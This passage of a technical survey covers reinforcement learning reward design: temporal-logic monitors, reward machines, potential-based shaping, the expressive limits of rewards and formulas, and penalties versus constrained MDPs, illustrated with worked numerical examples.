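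In their cart-pole task, a cart must keep a pole upright. The value of "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The formula "always balanced" has a weight of 4. If the pole's largest angle so far is 0.05 radians, the monitor's reward is about 3.0 per step. If the pole then wobbles to 0.15 radians, the running minimum of "balanced" drops to 0.28, and the reward is at most about 1.1 per step for the rest of the run, however steady the pole is.

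Adalat and Belardinelli do not prove that their rewards preserve the best policy, and in general the rewards do not. Suppose the warehouse monitor's value reaches 0.9 on the tenth step, when the robot is just outside B, and the run ends on delivery or after 100 steps. Without discounting, a robot that waits there collects a total reward of more than 80, while one that delivers on the next step collects at most 11.

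The tests covered twelve standard environments and compared three sources of reward: the quantitative monitor, a Boolean monitor that gives a reward only when the formula is true, and the environment's hand-written reward. Each figure below is a separate measure of task completion, averaged over training.

| Environment | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
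| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 4.8% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Pendulum | 45.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Mountain Car | 37.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Taxi | 46.5% | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| Frozen Lake | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments, often by a small margin. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in it. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance measures on such grids ignore obstacles and so encourage exploration in the wrong places. The hand-written reward did better than the quantitative monitor in nine of the twelve environments. In the cart-pole test, task completion was measured as the average of the two quantities used in the quantitative monitor's reward, which favours that monitor.

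### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Bozkurt and colleagues keep the measurements but replace the robustness score with a reward machine that has clocks. For example, a rule might require the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target. Each visit starts a clock, and the machine checks whether the agent returns before the clock runs out. The machine's memory is a list of clock readings and states. The agent observes this list together with the environment, so the reward is Markovian.

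A condition on a measurement can be partly true. If the target region runs from 3 to 5, an agent at 3 counts as 50% inside, one at 3.1 as 60%, and one at 3.5 or 4 as fully inside. The machine can be in several states at once, in these proportions, and the reward at each step is proportional to the share in accepting states. That share can never exceed 1, so going far inside the region in one run cannot make up for failing in another, as it can with robustness scores.

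The guarantee is weaker than policy invariance. A policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but for any other policy the return is only a lower bound on its satisfaction probability. A policy earns the full return only if it is in accepting states at every step, which is impossible in a task such as "eventually at A" if the robot starts elsewhere. The policy with the highest return may therefore not be the most likely to satisfy the formula. The memory list also has a fixed capacity, 50 entries in the experiments, and the machine treats any entry that does not fit as a failure.

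The experiments used five simulated control tasks, from cart-pole to a robotic hand. The agent had to move a signal above 3 and then below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. In the full version, it also had to return the signal to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents learned from robustness scores and either saw the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal or used a recurrent network as memory. All agents trained with PPO for 400,000 steps, with five runs per method.

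Without the deadline, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and did better than the comparison agents in every environment except one robot arm, where the others were competitive. With the deadline, the comparison agents did much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the best possible rate. A variant without partial truth satisfied the formula about as often but usually with smaller margins, so most of the improvement in satisfaction comes from the automaton's memory.

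Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas more simply, to trigger moves in a reward machine whose rewards the designer sets by hand. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on grids of increasing size, with five training runs per method. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents trained with the reward machine took 27 steps on average, while those trained with the environment's own reward took 926. Judging by the average scores, only one of the latter five learned the task.

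In one cart-pole task, the cart must visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. Each step gives a reward of 1 at first, 2 after the visit to A, and 10 in B. Some agents learned to stay on the left and received 2 per step, for a total of about 800. After the addition of a formula that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting anywhere between steps 100 and 200, all ten training runs reached about 3,000. The extra rule changes the task, so no theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but here the intended behaviour never triggers the rule.

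### Potentials over automaton states

Adding the discounted change in a potential to a reward does not change the best policy, and it is natural to assign the potentials to the states of an automaton. In the warehouse, suppose the potential is 0.5 while the automaton is in "seeking B" and 0 in every other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Reaching A then adds 0.45 to the reward. Each further step before the delivery subtracts 0.05, and delivering the box or entering O subtracts 0.5. Once discounted, these amounts cancel over the run, so the robot gets early credit for the pickup and loses it later.

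Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. Their program treats the reward machine as a small environment in which the agent can choose any label at each step, and calculates the best return from each state. In the warehouse example, the best return is 1 in "seeking B", one move from the reward, and 0.9 in "seeking A", two moves away. The potential of each state is minus its best return, and 0 in "done" and "failed". The table compares the resulting shaping rewards with those from the simple potential.

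| Event | 0.5 in "seeking B" | Camacho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step while seeking A | 0 | 0.09 |
| Reaching A | 0.45 | 0 |
| Ordinary step while seeking B | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Delivering the box | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Entering O while seeking A | 0 | 0.90 |
| Entering O while seeking B | −0.50 | 1.00 |

The automatic version gives the robot no reward for the pickup and a large one for entering O. The best policy is still the same, because every run collects a total shaping reward of 0.9 after discounting, and only a delivery adds the task reward. A robot that enters O on its first step gets the 0.9 all at once, and one that wanders forever gets it as 0.09 per step.

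Camacho and colleagues chose the minus sign to encourage the agent to move towards completion. But by Wiewiora's equivalence, a tabular learner with this potential behaves as if its Q-values had started at −0.9 and −1, below their true values, which can make a goal harder to find. Even so, adding the potentials to QRM, which already relabels experience for every machine state, clearly sped up learning in an office gridworld and a Minecraft-like gridworld, where the agent used tables. It made no difference in a domain with moving coloured balls, where the agent used neural networks. Camacho and colleagues ran each method 30 times on four office tasks, ten Minecraft-like tasks and ten ball tasks.

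Both potentials depend only on the automaton state, so a step towards A and a step away from it earn the same shaping reward. The robot still has to find A by exploring.

### Advice for endless tasks

Policy invariance takes a different form when the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for finding trash, which tends to appear near people. The designer offers the formula "always human visible" as advice. The task reward stays the same, and the robot may violate the formula if doing so earns more reward.

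This method assigns potentials to pairs of states and actions, not to automaton states. The potential is 1 if the robot can be certain of keeping the formula true after taking that action. Otherwise it is a lower number, such as minus the distance to the nearest state from which the robot can be certain of this. On each move, the robot gains the potential of the best action in the new state and loses that of the action it has just taken. If it follows the optimal policy, these gains and losses cancel except at the two ends of the run, so their effect on the average reward shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

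For other policies they may not cancel, so the robot has to correct for the potential when it chooses an action. Suppose following the person is truly worth 5 and sweeping the corridor 4.5, and their potentials are 1 and 0. The shaped learner's values are the true values minus the potentials, 4 and 4.5, so it would wrongly choose the corridor. Adding the potentials back gives 5 and 4.5. Jiang and colleagues prove that this correction recovers the optimal policy for any potential, even one based on bad advice.

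They tested this by advising a robot to stay in the kitchen, comparing shaping with ordinary learning and with a shield that blocked actions against the advice, over 100 runs each. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shield did well from the start, shaping soon caught up, and ordinary learning lagged behind. When parts of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shield kept the robot from ever discovering this. With shaping, the robot learned to sweep the corridor too, and still learned faster than it did without advice.

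Computing such a potential requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. For a cart-pole task, the researchers approximated the possible moves by predicting the cart's next position from its speed. The published method also requires a task reward that depends only on the current state and action, so it would need an extension to handle an endless patrol specified by a formula.

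### Potentials for ranked requirements

Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) uses measurements in the potential itself, so it can give feedback on every step. Berducci and colleagues divide a task's requirements into safety, a single target and comfort, in decreasing order of importance. In their example, a car must never hit a wall, must complete a lap, and should if possible keep to the centre of the track, stay within two speed limits and steer gently and smoothly.

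Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1 in the current state. The potential adds up all the scores after multiplying each by the scores of every more important requirement. With a safety score of 1, 40% of the lap complete and the five comfort scores adding up to 4, the potential is

1 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 × 4 = 3

The value is 5 at 80% of the lap, but it drops to 0 at any point if the car touches the wall. A swerve that lowers the comfort total from 4 to 3 reduces the value by 0.4 early in the lap and by 0.8 near the end. The designer ranks the classes of requirements but does not have to choose weights.

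The agent gets the task reward only for meeting the target, and a safety violation ends the run. Berducci and colleagues prove that HPRS preserves the best policy for this reward when runs end and rewards are not discounted. If so, comfort cannot affect which policies are best, since a jerky lap gets the same task reward as a smooth one. Yet in their experiments, adding the comfort requirements improved comfort in every task. Training may have settled on the smoother of several equally good policies. Or the potential may not have been 0 when runs ended. Comfort in the final state would then change the return, and the guarantee would not strictly hold.

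The tests covered eight simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, a two-legged walker on easy and hard ground, two driving tasks and a humanoid, with ten training runs and 500 evaluation episodes per task. A separate measure ranked behaviour by safety first, then reaching the target, then comfort. HPRS matched or beat rewards that experts wrote for each environment. Agents trained on robustness scores either rushed to the target unsafely or became so cautious that they never reached it. Weighted sums of the requirements worked on some tasks but did poorly on the harder ones, and the results depended on the weights.

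The researchers also trained driving policies in simulation and transferred them to one-tenth-scale race cars. They scanned their laboratory tracks into the simulator and randomized the sensor noise and motor response so that the policies would tolerate differences from the real cars. Each policy read a laser scanner and set the speed and steering angle ten times a second. One car completed a full lap of a narrow track with tight turns, and another followed a leading car at a comfortable distance. The researchers gave no success rates for these demonstrations. The method needs scores that change smoothly. The researchers tried it with up to seven requirements.

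### Paying for partial success

Preserving the best policy is a drawback if the agent cannot complete the task. If someone has blocked the door to B, every policy earns a task reward of 0, and potential-based shaping leaves them all equally good. Kwon and colleagues want the agent to get as far as it can in such cases, so they give up policy invariance and reward progress without later subtracting that reward.

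The method calculates each automaton state's distance from success, which is the sum of the difficulties of the moves still needed. A move is more difficult when fewer of the possible labels trigger it. In one example, a robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order and avoid a yellow one, within 25 steps. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 when the robot holds one flag, and 0 at success. The reward for a move is how much it reduces the distance. One variant also gives a penalty for each step spent in the same automaton state.

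Neither reward works at first, as the returns of three policies show for a discount factor of 0.9:

| Policy | Progress reward | With penalty | Progress reward after update | With penalty after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then time runs out | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue after 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
| Yellow flag after 5 steps, run ends | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

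The progress reward favours the quick single flag, because discounting shrinks the rewards on the longer route. With the penalty, the best policy is to hit the yellow flag and end the run. The method therefore checks the success rate at regular intervals. If the rate is too low, it adds a large number, here 100, to the distance of every state that is at least as far from success as the closest state the current policy reaches. Collecting the second flag then reduces the distance by 101 instead of 1, and the successful policy has the highest return under both rewards.

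Kwon and colleagues prove that, with a large enough increase, at least one optimal policy makes the greatest possible progress after finitely many updates. Progress means the furthest automaton state the policy has any chance of reaching. A policy that completes the task in 1% of runs counts as making full progress, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a high probability of completing the task.

They compared the method with reward-machine algorithms that used potential-based shaping, in four domains with ten trials each. Every domain had a deterministic version, a noisy version and a version in which part of the task was impossible. The adaptive rewards generally led to faster learning and better policies. The gap was largest in the partly impossible versions, where the comparison agents failed to learn effectively. In the noisy office gridworld, however, the reward-machine algorithms QRM and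 CRM did better. The researchers suggest that the adaptive agent went to the nearer coffee machine, which made the rest of its route longer.

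## Objectives each approach can and cannot express

Potential-based shaping does not let a designer express any new objectives, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Other shaping bonuses can change the objective, but the designer could have written the new objective directly as a reward function. Comparing what the two approaches can express therefore means comparing reward functions with formulas.

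### A round trip

Suppose a corridor has three cells, s, m and t, in that order. A robot starts in s, moves one cell on every step, and must go to t and then return to s. The formula for this task is "eventually (at t and eventually at s)". Jothimurugan and colleagues use this return trip to show the limits of Markovian rewards.

A designer might give a reward of 1 for entering t and 1 for entering s. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that travels the whole corridor back and forth earns 1 on every second step, for a return of about 4.74. A robot that goes to m and then shuttles between m and t forever earns the same return but never goes back to s. If the reward for t is higher, shuttling between m and t becomes the only best policy, and if the reward for s is higher, the best policy is to shuttle between s and m.

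No other Markovian reward solves the problem, because the rewards available from m onwards don't depend on what the robot did earlier. If moving from m to t is optimal before the robot has visited t, and moving from m to s is optimal afterwards, then both moves are optimal at any time. A robot that always moves from m to t is then also optimal, even though it fails the task.

A reward machine with one state for the way out and one for the way back solves this problem. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, so they can reward any pattern of events that a finite automaton can recognize.

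### Sets and rankings of policies

To find out which tasks a reward can express, researchers first have to decide what a task is. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three definitions:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same return and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns, as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
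- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave some unranked. The returns must agree with the ranking.
- **An ordering of runs of a fixed length.** An example is "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty".

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each of its three definitions of a task, some task in some environment cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward. In a version of one of its examples, a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it shows either a red or a green light. The acceptable policies are the two that show red in exactly one room. Under a Markovian reward, each room's contribution to the return depends only on the light shown in that room. The returns of red-green and green-red therefore have the same sum as those of red-red and green-green.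 If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher, so no Markovian reward can express the task.

Markovian rewards on the robot's position also cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no such reward makes those four better than all the others. A formula can express both tasks. For the lights, the designer writes "always red in the first room and always green in the second, or the reverse".

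Neither a reward nor a formula can express an objective that accepts one policy and rejects another when the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same runs, so they have the same return under every reward and the same probability of satisfying every formula.

These failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

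One algorithm takes a finite environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When the task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each one visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, and solves a system of linear inequalities for the rewards. It runs in polynomial time but requires the transition probabilities. Knowing the environment matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

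### Balance, risk and possibility

If the task is to follow a single deterministic policy, a Markovian reward can always make that policy optimal, for instance by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider optimality alone too weak a standard. An agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. They apply this stricter standard to three kinds of task.

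One kind combines several rewards. Suppose a robot supplies two shops, and three policies deliver the following average numbers of boxes:

| Policy | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Worst-served shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour shop 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Favour shop 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A designer who judges by the worst-served shop ranks the balanced policy first. If each box for shop 1 earns w and each box for shop 2 earns 1 − w, the balanced policy scores 4 for every w, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no weighting ranks it first. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes judging by the worst result, giving one reward strict priority over another, and counting how many targets a policy meets. It also excludes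 maximizing one reward while keeping another above a limit. A formula can set a target for both shops, such as "at least four boxes at each", which each run either meets or does not.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. Suppose the designer dislikes variation and scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number.

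Economists usually model caution by applying a function such as the square root to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate compare a sure return of 5 with a 50% chance of 11. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but after taking square roots the sure return is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. They proved that a designer generally cannot build this caution into a Markovian reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two such rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same way, one return must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, and taking a square root does not produce such a copy. The designer may still be able to express caution in a particular environment. If each run gives only one reward, for example, the designer can replace it with its square root. But that new reward would not produce the same behaviour in an environment where rewards accumulate.

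Skalse and Abate's third kind of task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need not go back, but it must never enter a state from which it could not. For any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalize them. But those states depend on the transition probabilities, so no single reward function expresses the instruction in every environment.

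LTL cannot express this instruction either, since its formulas refer only to events in the run. If the robot enters a storeroom and works there for the rest of the run, the sequence of states is the same whether or not the door locked behind it. The formula "always eventually at the start" would instead require the robot to keep going back. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express many statements about possibility because it has operators for the different ways a run could continue. Skalse and Abate suggest that such instructions would help an agent trained in an imperfect simulator, because avoiding states from which an accident could quickly follow leaves a margin for the simulator's errors.

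### When rewards are enough

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to finite histories of observations and actions. They show that a Markovian reward can represent the preferences if and only if these meet five conditions:

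- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
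- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern for rational choice under uncertainty. They alone guarantee a reward of some kind, since the designer can pay the agent at each step for the change in the value of its history so far. That reward may depend on the whole history. With the fifth condition, the value of a history h that begins with step t takes the form

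value(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × value(h)

where r is a Markovian reward. The discount factor γ(t) can differ from step to step, which the standard setup does not allow.

The task with the lights violates the fifth condition because the designer prefers green in the second room after red in the first, and red after green. Multiplying a difference by a nonnegative factor cannot reverse its sign. The designer can fix this by adding memory to the state, and Bowling and colleagues note that the same change works for their example with the random payment.

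Memory does not help when a goal violates the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer may think that neither of two outcomes is better, yet not think they are equally good, and a numerical score cannot represent that. Formulas have the same limitation because satisfaction probabilities are also numbers. Some objectives with a limit on cost violate the independence and continuity axioms.

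### What a true-or-false verdict leaves out

A formula divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't, but many objectives require finer distinctions. The table compares three warehouse policies with deterministic outcomes. The reward is 1 on delivery, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Policy | Eventually at B | At B within 15 steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver on step 10 | true | true | 0.91 |
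| Deliver on step 20 | true | false | 0.83 |
| Never deliver | false | false | 0 |

The reward ranks all three policies in order. Each formula ranks two of them equally, as any formula must, because without random outcomes each policy satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1. With random outcomes, satisfaction probabilities can fall between 0 and 1, but they measure how often a policy succeeds, not how well.

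The same limitation affects "deliver as many boxes as possible". Suppose a steady policy delivers four boxes in every run, and an erratic one delivers six in half its runs and none in the rest. An undiscounted reward of 1 per box favours the steady policy, which earns 4 per run on average against 3 for the erratic one. Under the formula "at least five boxes", the steady policy never succeeds and the erratic one succeeds in half its runs. Under "at least four boxes", the steady policy is better, but it ties with a policy that always delivers ten. The ranking depends on a threshold that isn't in the original objective.

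A formula also cannot express trade-offs. If a box is worth three units of battery charge, a run that delivers five boxes and uses 10 units has a net value of 5. A run with six boxes and 14 units has a value of 4, and one with six boxes and 11 units has a value of 7. A reward function can express this as a weighted sum. A formula can set limits, such as "at least six boxes and at most 12 units", but it only separates runs that meet the limits from runs that don't. Robustness scores and quantitative monitors give runs more than two values, but the designer has to choose and justify the scales.

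Finally, LTL cannot express tasks that require counting without an upper limit. Suppose the robot must collect all the full crates from A, however many there are, and then bring back the same number of empty ones. The automaton for a formula has a fixed number of states. If it has ten, at least two of the counts from 0 to 10 lead to the same state. From there it treats the two counts alike, although they require different numbers of empty crates. LTL can express the task if the number of crates has a fixed maximum. Reward machines have the same limitation.

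### Seventeen ways of stating an objective

These examples suggest that neither rewards nor formulas are more expressive overall. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves this by comparing 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markovian rewards, reward machines, LTL and the average reward per step. Each gives a ranking of policies. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

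Reward machines, LTL, average reward and two other methods can each express a task that the other four cannot. One of the two subtracts a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for example to keep its choices varied. The other applies a function to the expected return.

Part of the reason is that a small change to a policy changes its discounted return only slightly, even with a reward machine. Suppose the robot stands beside area O and enters it on each step with probability ε. Any ε above 0 makes "always not in O" certain to fail, so the formula ranks never entering O first and all the other policies equal. If the discounted return were the same for every ε above 0, it would also have that value at 0, so no reward machine can produce this ranking with discounting. Average reward can produce this kind of ranking, but it is unaffected by events that happen only early in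 a run, like the robot's single visit to its charger in the earlier example.

The method that applies a function to the expected return can express some objectives that LTL and reward machines cannot. For example, a designer may want a task completed with a probability of at least 0.5 and be indifferent to any improvement beyond that. LTL and reward machines cannot express this because they score individual runs, and the average of any such score would keep rising with the probability of success.

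Subramani and colleagues found ways of stating objectives, such as an arbitrary function of the probabilities of all possible runs, that can express everything the practical ones can. They suspect that none of these is tractable to optimize in general. Some are also hard for the designer to specify. One matches the expressiveness of the others at its level only if the designer may use a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which means 40,000 reward functions on a floor of 100 cells with four moves.

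The comparison covers only finite environments, which excludes, for example, a robot arm with continuous joint angles. It also covers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. This restriction matters for formulas, which often require memory. In the three-cell corridor, a robot that always makes the same move in m cannot complete the round trip, so in practice the agent would also observe the automaton's state. The researchers report that many, but not all, of their results carry over to policies with memory.

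The comparison also considers each environment separately, which in effect lets the designer choose the reward or formula after seeing the environment. In practice the designer has to choose without knowing the transition probabilities, and Alur and colleagues showed that no discounted reward captures "eventually at the goal" under this condition. The designer may therefore be unable to write a reward for a ranking that a reward could express if the environment were known.

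### Counters and stacks

Several extensions of reward machines give them more memory. *Counting reward automata* add variables that the machine can increase, decrease and test for zero. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a grid of letters. The agent must visit A until, after a random number of visits, the A turns into a B. It must then visit B, and then visit C as many times as it visited A. The machine needs only two non-terminal states and one counter, which goes up at A and down at C. With two or more counters, such a machine can compute anything a computer program can.

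The agent's policy must then take the counters into account. Bester and colleagues limit the length of runs, which limits how high the counters can go. On a floor of 100 cells, with two unfinished machine states and runs of up to 200 steps, one counter gives up to about 40,000 combinations of cell, machine state and counter value. A second counter raises that to about 8 million. Since the agent can simulate the counters, it can also relabel its experience for other counter values, as it does for the states of an ordinary reward machine.

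*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a list in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. In the paper's example, an agent finds treasure in a maze and must leave by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, it removes the moves one by one and checks that the agent makes the opposite move each time. A reward machine with a stack can express more tasks than one with a single counter, but fewer than one with two counters.

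A policy that uses the whole stack can be very large, because there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks with four directions and up to 20 recorded moves. In the maze, however, the agent needs only the top item to know its next move, and that item has five possible values, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top k items. They show that these policies can do as well as policies that use the whole stack if the best actions and their values never depend on the items further down. A designer can check this condition by solving the task with the full stack, but only if the environment's probabilities are known and runs have a maximum length.

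Two counters can in principle simulate a stack, but they must encode its contents as numbers. For a task that requires repeating a sequence of 0s and 1s in reverse, the number of counter values grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, because the machine must distinguish every possible sequence. Unlike with a stack, the policy cannot ignore most of this information, because the counters do not store recent moves separately.

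### Variables and data

A counting automaton can store a number in a counter but can only test whether that number is zero. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, use a language with variables, developed for checking running software. A designer can require a robot that moves north by some distance y to then move south by the same y, whatever y is. Another rule might send the robot to C if it has visited A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. An ordinary reward machine or a counting automaton needs a number of branches proportional to M for this second rule, while a specification in the Runtime Monitoring Language is equally short for any M.

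Donnelly and colleagues tested the language on a grid where the agent reads a number N from 1 to 10 and must later visit a letter N times. Agents using the language learned the task for every N. Counting automata failed when N was above 3, but the researchers had designed them to recognize numbers only up to 3. The comparison therefore shows how much a designer of counting automata must list in advance, not that the automata cannot do the task. For N up to 3, the counting automata with relabelling learned faster.

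Because variables can take any value, the monitor that tracks the specification may have infinitely many states, in which case standard tabular learning is not guaranteed to converge. The experiments avoided this problem by using tasks with finitely many monitor states. Donnelly and colleagues also do not establish exactly which tasks the language can express.

Other researchers have made the propositions richer instead of the memory. In *Do It for HER* (2026), Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues use a temporal logic for finite runs in which the basic statements can be formulas about numbers, identifiers or database entries. In their warehouse example, one statement is true when the robot is within a certain distance of the object, the object's identifier is H123 and its weight is below 10. The designer writes this condition inside the formula, and an existing program called an SMT solver evaluates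 it at each step. With ordinary propositions, someone would have to write a labelling function for it.

The full logic is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable, so Olivieri and colleagues remove the operators that refer to a variable's value at the next step. A designer can then write "the speed is always below 2", but not "the speed never rises by more than 0.1 from one step to the next", unless the state also records the previous speed. With this restriction, a program can replace each basic statement with an ordinary proposition and build a standard automaton. The designer can describe single moments in more detail than in ordinary temporal logic, but can express only the same patterns over time.

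The rewards are as sparse as those from any other formula. To compensate, the researchers combined the relabelling of automaton states with hindsight experience replay, which treats the state where a run ended as if it had been the goal. They tested four parking tasks with 20 training runs each. On one of the harder tasks, only agents that used both techniques learned to succeed. The combination was the best method or close to it on every task.

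## Constraints: penalties, limits and blocked actions

Many instructions concern things an agent should never do, or should do only rarely. A designer can penalize the unwanted event, limit how often it may happen, or block the actions that could cause it. Potential-based shaping cannot enforce such an instruction, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### The weight of a penalty

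Suppose a robot can choose between a risky route, which earns a reward of 10 but has a 5% chance of a collision, and a safe route, which earns 8. If each collision carries a penalty P, the risky route earns 10 − 0.05P on average, so the agent prefers it until P exceeds 40. If the chance of a collision is 1%, the threshold is 200. A penalty of 100 therefore makes the agent choose the safe route in the first case and the risky route in the second, so the effect of a given penalty depends on the environment. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about deep learning in general, arguing that a penalty weight only sets the importance of one quantity relative to others, often in different units, and rarely transfers from one problem to the next.

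A penalty also works badly when the designer wants collisions to be rare. With a penalty below 40, the agent collides in 5% of runs, and with one above 40 it never does. Suppose the designer would accept collisions in 2% of runs, and a third route has that risk and a reward of 8.5 before the penalty. It beats the risky route only if the penalty is above 50 and the safe one only if the penalty is below 25, so no penalty makes it the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues prove that a simple problem with one variable has the same flaw. They add that a designer can't check for the flaw in advance, because that would require solving the problem with the limit in place.

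Penalty weights are harder to set when there are several penalties. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, every weight produced a policy that met it, and many of these policies also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced a policy that met both and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

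### Limits and multipliers

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected costs stay within the limits. In the route example, a collision has a cost of 1, and the limit might be an expected cost of 0.02 per run. Taking the risky route 40% of the time gives a collision rate of 0.4 × 5% = 2% and an average reward of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8. This is the best policy within the limit, and it requires the agent to choose at random. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained MDP may not.

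The usual way to find such a policy is to keep the penalty but let the training program set its weight, which is then called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit and lowers it, to no less than 0, if the cost is below. Suppose each change is 100 times the difference between the collision rate and the limit, and the agent always learns the best route for the current multiplier:

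1. The multiplier starts at 0, so the agent takes the risky route. Its collision rate is 5%, and the multiplier rises by 100 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 3 per round.
2. After 14 rounds the multiplier is 42, and the agent switches to the safe route. The collision rate falls to 0.
3. The multiplier now falls by 2 per round until the risky route pays better again.

From then on, the multiplier stays near 40, and the agent takes the risky route in two rounds out of five. Its average collision rate over all these rounds exactly meets the limit. But the policy it has when training stops will collide in either 5% of runs or none.

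This oscillation also occurs in practice. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), it left one method's final policy violating the constraint, while two methods that damp the oscillation came close to the best permitted policy. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains why extreme limits seldom cause the problem. In the route example, the multiplier would rise above 40 and stay above it if the limit were 0, and would stay at 0 if the limit were above 5%.

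Even so, a multiplier is easier to set up than a penalty, because the designer states the limit directly. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalty weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. At the target, the multiplier method was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt would have required another training run.

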